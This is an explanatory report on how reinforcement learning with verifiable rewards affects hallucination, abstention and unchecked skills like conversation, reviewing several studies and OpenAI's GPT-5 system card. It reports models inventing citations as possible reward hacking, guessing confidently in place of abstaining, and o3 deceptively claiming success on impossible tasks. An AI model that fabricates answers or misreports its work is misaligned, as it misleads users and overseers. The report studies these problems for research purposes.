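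A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training data contain no errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

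This result applies only to pretrained models whose probabilities match the data. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle move a language model in that direction. According to Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't go far enough because developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong. Under such marking, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

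OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. If a right answer adds a point and a wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

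In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers. Four leading reasoning models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

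Their argument is mainly about how developers choose among models and training methods. RLVR applies the same marking scheme to every response during training. But tests that reward guessing also affect ordinary chat models, so we can predict that reasoning models will hallucinate more only if we also consider the direct pressure from the training reward.

### Objections to the incentive account

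*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the account treats a language model as if it had decided to guess. The paper argues, "The model does not choose between answering and not answering." On its account, the model only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating. This is a fair warning about the comparison with students in an exam, but it doesn't affect the covariance calculation, which requires only that some responses abstain and score differently from the others. Training can make "I don't know" more or less probable because it is a sequence of tokens too.

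Another objection is that some hallucination would remain under any incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination, which tests and rewards then increase. This fits with much of what Kalai and colleagues say about pretraining, but the two papers disagree about whether the baseline can reach zero. The program with the database shows that it can for a system that answers very little. It's much less clear that it can for a model that must be useful on a wide range of questions. Such a model has to estimate its own chance of being right before it can abstain in the right places, and no scoring rule gives it that ability directly.

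The evidence from existing models is also weaker than the theory. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested models at successive stages of training on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% after later training. But the rise was not largest where inventing a citation was most tempting, as Naboulsi had predicted before running any models.

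Another result fits the incentive account better. Asking explicitly for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the later models, but not in the three original pretrained ones. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations on request, including false ones. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking, and notes that a proof would require changing the reward during training. The study's models had also been through several kinds of training, so the rise can't be attributed specifically to RLVR.

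### Losses on requests outside the training set

The covariance with the reward describes the pressure on the model's answers to questions in the training set. If those are all mathematics problems, R isn't defined for a request to write a condolence letter, so the formula gives no prediction for it. The model's condolence letters can still get worse, because they depend on parameters that the mathematics training changes.

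Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s. It doesn't require a conflict between the old skill and the new reward, and may happen simply because nothing in the new training preserves the old skill. The risk grows as the policy drifts further from the original.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. This weakens the case that the damage is inherent. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty for the reinforcement learning runs. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, it trained dozens of versions with each method and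 compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and retention of earlier abilities.

Six tests unrelated to the new task measured forgetting in areas including general knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on these tests barely changed. The fine-tuned models improved only by losing a good deal of their old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference between the methods.

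To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller problem. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it could answer with any odd digit for odd or any even digit for even. It therefore had many ways to succeed, some closer than others to what it already did. Forgetting depended almost entirely on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. A simple curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this problem and 71% in the language models.

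Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model learns from its own responses. The policy that drops the wrong responses and keeps the right ones in their original proportions has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any policy that always answers correctly. The formula for p_L approaches this policy as L grows. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers that someone else wrote, which may be far from anything it would have produced.

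Two more experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that learns only from the model's own correct responses, without pushing down the wrong ones, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. In the digit problem, they also worked out the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the protection against forgetting comes from staying close to the original policy, which reinforcement learning tends to do but doesn't guarantee.

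A competing explanation for the difference, from *The Path Not Taken*, is that fine-tuning changes the network's principal weights while RLVR mostly avoids them. The paper also tries to explain why reinforcement learning seems to change so few parameters. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sparsity came from the low-precision number format common in training, which rounds away very small changes. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

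*RL's Razor* is strong evidence against the idea that training on checkable problems must erode everything else. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that they tested only models of moderate size and can't yet explain why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old skills. Commercial training runs may also be much longer, and if forgetting grows with divergence, a long enough run could still cause a lot of forgetting.

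None of the six tests measured writing quality, either. A small overall divergence can also hide the loss of a rare behaviour. Suppose the share of training questions on which a model abstains falls from 2% to 0.2%. The model has lost nine tenths of its abstentions, but this adds only about 0.03 to the KL divergence, whereas raising the share of right answers from 40% to 80% adds at least 0.38. A model can therefore forget little overall and still almost stop saying that it doesn't know, which is compatible with what Kirichenko and colleagues found in the Tulu 3 models after RLVR.

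### What a regression needs besides neglect

For a trait to get worse, either it must covary negatively with the reward on the training questions, or training must harm it by changing parameters it shares with the trained skill. Neither has to happen just because the reward ignores the trait. The definition of RLVR therefore does not support the strong form of the inherent damage position, that every unchecked skill must decline.

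Abstention comes closest to an inherent loss. When every training question has an answer and only right answers earn a point, an abstention can never score higher than a guess. But the developer can change the sign of the covariance while still using a verifier, by including unanswerable questions and giving one point for abstaining on them. This works even without penalising wrong answers. If the model can't tell which questions are unanswerable and gets 20% of the answerable ones right when it answers, abstention starts to become more common once unanswerable questions make up more than a sixth of the set. A model that can tell them apart can learn to abstain on the unanswerable questions and keep answering the rest.

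Researchers can't tell from the theory whether rewarding right answers will improve or harm literary style or long-range judgement. That depends on whether the trait accompanies right answers in the training data and on which network parameters it shares with the rewarded skills, so researchers have to train models and measure the effect.

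## What happens to other skills when researchers change only the training?

Comparisons between commercial models rarely isolate the effect of RLVR. Yin and colleagues came much closer by training copies of the same small model with the same algorithm and changing only the prompts and the reward. Their experiments give unusually clear evidence of how training on problems with an answer key affects conversation, a skill that can't be checked against one.

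### The same model with different prompts and rewards

Most of the runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Each run went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. Some runs used competition mathematics problems. Others used "Web" questions, which have reference answers and cover many subjects, though most are scientific. The rest used ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, or a mixture. Either a verifier or a reward model scored the responses.

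Two tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measured conversation. In both, an AI judge compares the tested model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval scores are also corrected for answer length. MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

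| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web prompts, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web prompts, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

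RLVR on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. The verifier could not check conversation, so the claim that all RLVR harms unchecked skills is false, at least for this model and these tests. The size of the rise is misleading, though, because the starting model was so bad at conversation. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses hit the length limit, compared with only 3% after RLVR. Learning to finish an answer probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

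Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. RLVR on mathematics barely changed its AlpacaEval score (20.8 before and 23.3 after) or its Arena-Hard score (26.0 before and 27.2 after). Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the two scores to 35.1 and 45.9. The mathematics training therefore preserved the model's conversational skill but did not improve it as much as chat training did.

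More RLVR did not close the gap. The Qwen model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through the mathematics problems, and ten more passes added less than three points. General-Reasoner-4B, which is the same size and was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

The verifier caused only part of the harm. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the verifier with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by 4.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the same replacement on Web questions. Two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways that matter for conversation, so even a reward that favoured good conversational answers could teach the model little about conversation.

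The model trained on chat almost matched the one trained on mathematics on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical. On harder problems from three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it scored 11.7%, compared with 14.3% for the model trained on mathematics and 7.7% for the untrained one. But the similar MATH500 scores may be partly due to memorisation. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from the same family, only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it still answered 58% correctly. On the same test with the newer 2025 AIME, it answered none correctly. If the 4-billion-parameter model had also memorised some MATH500 problems, many kinds of training might help it recall the answers.

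### Adding mathematics after conversation

The Llama run started from a model with modest conversational skill. Yin and colleagues ran a harder test on the chat-trained Qwen model, which had just made a larger gain in that skill. They gave it a second full round of training, this time RLVR on mathematics, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. When the second round used Web questions instead, the score fell only to 60.4.

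The first of these results is a modest regression. Chat training had raised the score by about 57 points, and RLVR on mathematics then lowered it by nine, roughly a sixth of the gain, without a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The final score was still far above the 29.9 that RLVR on mathematics reaches from the untrained model. The Arena-Hard score did not fall (79.4 before and 80.2 after). If training with a verifier itself lowered conversational quality, the Web questions should have done similar damage, since a verifier scored those too. The narrower range of the mathematics prompts is a more likely cause. This agrees with the covariance result, in which a reward has no direct effect on requests outside its training set.

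Even the nine-point fall is uncertain, because Yin and colleagues ran this sequence only once. They repeated another configuration with a different random seed, and the two AlpacaEval scores differed by only 1.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But the starting score of 61.2 may have been unusually high. Chat training with two smaller reward models gave 54.0 and 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while doing slightly better than the original on Arena-Hard.

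Some losses disappeared with more training. In a separate run that made one pass through the mathematics problems, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 58.5 to 7.3. After five passes, it was 81.1. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

Mixing mathematics and chat prompts from the start kept most of both gains. With an equal split of the two and one reward model for all prompts, the model scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Using a verifier for the mathematics half instead raised the MATH500 score to 81.0 and lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.5, while the Arena-Hard score stayed the same.

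AI judges, mainly Qwen2-72B-Instruct, produced all the conversation scores, and the results depend a good deal on which judge is used. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the runs, the chat-trained model still beat the one trained with RLVR on mathematics, but its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. They did not use the second judge on the model trained first on chat and then on mathematics. The reward model may also share some of the judges' preferences, which would raise the scores of models trained with it.

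The experiments also don't closely resemble the training of commercial reasoning models. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Training capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and a typical MATH500 solution after training was about 500 tokens long, so the experiments don't test long chains of thought. None of the tests measured whether a model responds "I don't know" to questions it can't answer.

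In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gain over to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B models on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. The models trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Like the forgetting experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, these results suggest that some of the damage people attribute to reasoning training comes from imitation.

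Conversation tests can miss narrower losses. *PerMix-RLVR* reports that RLVR weakens persona expression, a model's ability to take on a character assigned in the prompt. A maths verifier does not reward staying in character.

### Why two studies disagree about hallucination

Researchers who compared finished models disagree about how reasoning training affects factual accuracy. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) concluded that it makes hallucination much worse, while *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a full training pipeline reduces it. The researchers disagree even about the same two models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In the table, higher scores are better.

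| Test | V3 | R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA (in Chinese), truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval, right choice between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |

Much of the conflict comes from what each test counts. Yao and colleagues count right answers, so a false statement and an "I don't know" score the same. Li and Ng's two truthfulness tests count untruthful answers, so a model isn't penalized for declining to answer.

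Tu and colleagues report that V3 left 480 questions unattempted in a factual test, while R1 left only 81. On the questions that both attempted, R1 was more accurate, with 34.6% right against V3's 27.5%. But its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest. Like o3, R1 may have given both more right answers and more false ones, which would make both studies correct.

Abstention can't explain the fall on HaluEval, where the model only has to pick the correct answer from two. Li and Ng read 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to mistakes in the chain of thought, so at least on this test, R1's reasoning seems to have led it away from correct answers.

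Some of Li and Ng's other comparisons are less convincing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 chose correctly on only 11.6% of the HaluEval questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of its responses probably failed to state a usable choice. Four of the six model pairs in their main comparison include a model that was also trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. In their results, o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

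Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training method. The four trained first to imitate worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning were all more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. Three models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost 5.6 to 29.9 points on TriviaQA. Five trained only to imitate solutions lost 0.4 to 9.6 points on the average of the two tests.

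Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero, one of the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, got stuck repeating the same faulty idea in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6% for a model that had gone through both stages. In one example, it repeated itself endlessly and never gave an answer, so not every wrong answer in this study was a false statement. Better training could plausibly fix the repetition without teaching the model any new facts.

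Yao and colleagues also argue that the weaker pipelines erase a model's internal sense of whether it knows an answer. Their better evidence is that DeepMath-Zero's confidence, measured by how often it repeated the same answer over ten attempts, matched its accuracy less well than its base model's did. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe's published accuracies are hard to trust because almost all of them are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, which is suspiciously low for a yes-or-no classifier, since reversing its answers would make it 84.5% accurate.

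The four successful models differ from the others in the content of their training as well as the order of its stages. R1's later training included writing and other non-reasoning tasks, while the models with reinforcement learning alone received little training besides RLVR. The full pipeline may have protected factual recall because it covered more kinds of tasks. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves and call for studies with stricter controls.

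### Li and Ng's three causes

Li and Ng propose three reasons why a reward for right answers should produce hallucinations. One is unstable learning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer produces no update at all, and a right one produces an update of some size G. The average update is then pG, and its variance is p(1 − p)G². Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

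√((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 but about 10 at p = 0.01, so at the lower value the model learns nothing from most attempts and then makes a sudden jump.

Their next reason is randomness. A model that seldom finds the right answer has to keep trying varied responses, and Li and Ng argue that this makes false statements more likely. Their last reason is that a model can get stuck. If it always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt scores 0, so the reward doesn't push it toward a different one.

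These arguments explain why RLVR can fail to teach a model the answers to hard questions, but they don't show that it makes the model less truthful. An update of zero leaves a false belief unchanged, and a model can't be both too random and too fixed on the same question. The arguments also don't cover models trained only by imitation, which had some of the worst scores in Li and Ng's comparison. Researchers have more directly tested the simpler explanation that an ordinary verifier gives no credit for abstaining.

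### How RLVR removes "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters refused to answer before and after RLVR. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems and instructed them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

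The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make these from ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. Answering "I don't know" earned a point on the unanswerable problems and nothing on the rest. The table compares ordinary RLVR with RLVR on this mixture. The last column averages their results on five mathematics tests.

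| Model | Refused unanswerable mathematics | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Correct on answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The repair lowered accuracy by two to four points on average. The largest losses, of up to ten points, were on a set of only 40 problems. The three larger models refused most of the unanswerable problems and still solved nearly as many of the answerable ones, so they must have learned to tell most of them apart. The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. A higher share lowered the other models' accuracy further. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell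 from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues take the improvement on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might be refusing answerable ones too. Their data also had flaws. In a sample they checked of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

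### Giving a wrong answer a lower score than no answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the reward itself. It trained two models on factual questions with GRPO, changing only the score for abstaining. In one version, a right answer earned +1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned −1. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to scoring right answers 1 and everything else 0. In the other version, called TruthRL, an abstention earned 0.

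The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over four question sets. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two rates. In some tests, the models could consult retrieved documents.

| Model and test | Outcome | Before training | Two-valued reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no documents | Correct | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| | Wrong | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
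| | Abstained | 14.8 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama 8B, documents | Correct | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 |
| | Wrong | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 |
| | Abstained | 8.2 | 0.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 7B, no documents | Correct | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| | Wrong | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 |
| | Abstained | 15.9 | 0.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 7B, documents | Correct | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| | Wrong | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 |
| | Abstained | 14.9 | 2.0 | 47.8 |

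The two-valued reward nearly eliminated abstention. For Llama without documents, abstentions fell by 14.8 points, while right answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2. Tu and colleagues warn about this pattern, arguing that some reported gains from RLVR come from turning abstentions into confident answers.

TruthRL reduced wrong answers by far more than it reduced right ones, but accuracy was 5.7 to 10.3 points lower than with the two-valued reward. The losses were smaller compared with the untrained models, and with documents Llama gained 6.7 points. But the two-valued run shows what the same amount of training could have achieved if accuracy were all that mattered. On the hardest set of questions without documents, Qwen ended up abstaining about 91% of the time, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

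Developers can adjust this trade-off. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of a on CRAG, the benchmark they had trained on, using Llama with retrieved documents. The accuracy figures are calculated from their results.

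| Score for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving the setting from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. The next step reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. None of the three settings made the model refuse everything, as Che and colleagues observed under some penalties.

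The training did not harm mathematics either. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 83.0% to 84.6% after TruthRL, although that training used only factual questions.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Li and Ng designed a method called FSPO to keep training from reinforcing false sentences in correct responses. For questions that come with Wikipedia passages, a second model checks whether the passages support or contradict each sentence of the reasoning. If a response does better than its group, training makes its sentences more likely, except for those the passages contradict, which become less likely. If a response does worse than its group, training still makes its supported sentences more likely.

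Li and Ng used FSPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its MATH500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on both tests, so the added checks did no visible harm to mathematics. The mathematics score fell only when Li and Ng increased the number of factual questions to 8,000.

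*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar check with a reward for abstaining. It splits the chain of thought into separate factual claims and rewards the share that a knowledge base supports. A right answer adds 2 points, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and right answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five of the 300.

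Accuracy on other tasks did not clearly decline. The model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 40.9% to 36.9% in a single run, but rose from 45.5% to 47.0% when Ren and colleagues averaged five responses to each question.

They also tested the parts of the reward separately. With a reward only for correct formatting, 74.0% of the model's SimpleQA answers were wrong. Adding the check on its reasoning raised this to 80.7%. Adding the scores for right answers and refusals, without the reasoning check, lowered it to 60.7%. When they used the full method but penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers, the figure was 78.7%. Almost all the benefit on this test therefore came from scoring refusals above wrong answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Ng's results, because HaluEval questions include the right answer as one of two choices, and better reasoning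 can help a model pick it. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts that a model this small mostly doesn't have, and checking its reasoning can't supply them.

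## Did the drop in hallucinations from o3 to GPT-5 show that the problem was temporary?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about four months after o3. People who think the losses in early reasoning models were temporary rely mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that the new reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made far fewer false statements than o3 on most tests. OpenAI also released a faster model, gpt-5-main, which it doesn't list among its reasoning models and treats as the successor to GPT-4o. Readers can therefore use the card to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3, both reasoning models, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, both ordinary ones.

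### Answers to ChatGPT users

For its main test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A grading model, which could also search, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for minor and major errors. The figures below are OpenAI's, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | False claims per response |
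|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The average gpt-5-thinking response had about 6% fewer correct claims than the average o3 response and about 70% fewer false ones, so the drop in hallucinations did not come mainly from making fewer claims overall.

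But o3 was hardly worse than GPT-4o on this test. Its claims were false about as often, and its responses contained a major error only slightly more often. gpt-5-thinking did better than both models, but that doesn't show that a loss had been reversed.

The exact rates are also uncertain. When people independently judged the claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. Even so, 25% disagreement is high for a test that puts the best model's error rate at 4.5%. The checked claims probably included a higher share of flagged claims than usual. If they had been typical, the grader would have flagged at most about 13% of them, so at least 12% would have to be claims that it accepted and people rejected, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion.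 The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, because the same grader marked all four.

Outside testing at the time found a much smaller change, though on a different task. According to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, the AI company Vectara measured a "grounded" hallucination rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. Grounded tests measure whether a model adds unsupported statements when it works from a supplied document. GPT-4o already rarely did this, so GPT-5 had little room to improve.

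### Biographies written from memory

Search can hide what a model does when it doesn't know something, so OpenAI also ran tests with search turned off, using prompts from two public benchmarks. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. LongFact asks for detailed responses about broad concepts or specific objects, such as a person or place.

This time o3 graded the responses, including its own. It listed the relevant factual claims in each response, then checked them online in batches of ten, with up to three searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The table gives false claims as a percentage of all claims. OpenAI charted the results without search. The last column comes from a separate OpenAI chart that left out the two ordinary models.

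| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies | Biographies, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | – |
| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 | – |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

OpenAI gave no table of these numbers, so the match between bars and models depends on the order of the legend. The match is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3. The bars assigned to o3 are five to seven times as high as gpt-5-thinking's on every test, and no other model's bars are. The bars for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are so close in height that swapping them would change little.

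Hallucinations rose and then fell most clearly in the biographies. Without search, about one in 18 of GPT-4o's claims was false, compared with nearly one in four for o3 and one in 27 for gpt-5-thinking. On the two LongFact sets, the error rate also rose with o3, but with gpt-5-thinking it fell only roughly to GPT-4o's level, not below it.

Search cut the share of false claims in o3's biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%. This probably explains why o3 looked no worse than GPT-4o on ChatGPT traffic, where search is on by default. Developers who build on OpenAI's models often leave search off, so o3's hallucinations would have affected them more.

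The comparison with GPT-4o can't show that reasoning training caused the loss, since OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two models. OpenAI didn't report o1's results on these tests, but o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on PersonQA, so the high rates may be specific to o3 and o4-mini. The hallucination results for GPT-5 don't include PersonQA, the source of o3's well-known 33% hallucination rate, so the biographies are the nearest substitute.

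A model can also lower its rate of false claims by leaving out uncertain ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same 3.7% rate on biographies as gpt-5-thinking, even though it correctly answers only 22% of SimpleQA's factual questions, compared with 55% for the larger model. It presumably matched the larger model's rate by being more selective about what it included. OpenAI instructed the grader to look for false claims but gave it no criteria for what a good biography should contain. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of claims per response, so we can't tell whether the new models' biographies were as informative as o3's.

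### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says that one focus of GPT-5's training was reducing factual hallucinations. It trained the models to search effectively and to make fewer false statements when relying on their own knowledge, with particular attention to "complex, open-ended, fact-seeking prompts". It did not publish the reward it used for this.

OpenAI was more open about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On its test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. OpenAI was therefore willing to base a reward on a trait that has no answer key, but we can't infer from this how it rewarded factual accuracy.

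OpenAI gave the most detail about training the model to admit failure. It says reasoning models deceive users because attempts that only seem successful earn a high reward, an explanation close to the incentive account of hallucination. To counter the deception, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for honestly admitting this.

Some of these were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as a lack of network access or a project far too large to finish. In others, the model needed a tool, such as web search, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes. OpenAI also removed essential parts of users' requests, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models had often invented an answer in such cases.

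Shi and colleagues had used the same idea when they mixed unanswerable problems into the training of small models.

OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations. When a question depended on a missing image, o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken search tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%, and on impossible coding tasks it fell from 47% to 17%. The coding tasks included 11 kinds of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of them.

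The improvement on AbstentionBench was much smaller. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, up from 44% for o3. The failure rate therefore fell by about a sixth, from 56% to 47%, whereas failures on the other three tests fell by between 64% and 90%.

The difference suggests that the gains depended on how closely a test resembled the training. OpenAI trained on almost exactly these cases of missing images, broken tools and blocked coding tasks, while AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions. If gpt-5-thinking had become more honest about its limits in general, it should have improved more on AbstentionBench. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark, since some of its questions are matters of opinion, which a model can reasonably answer instead of abstaining.

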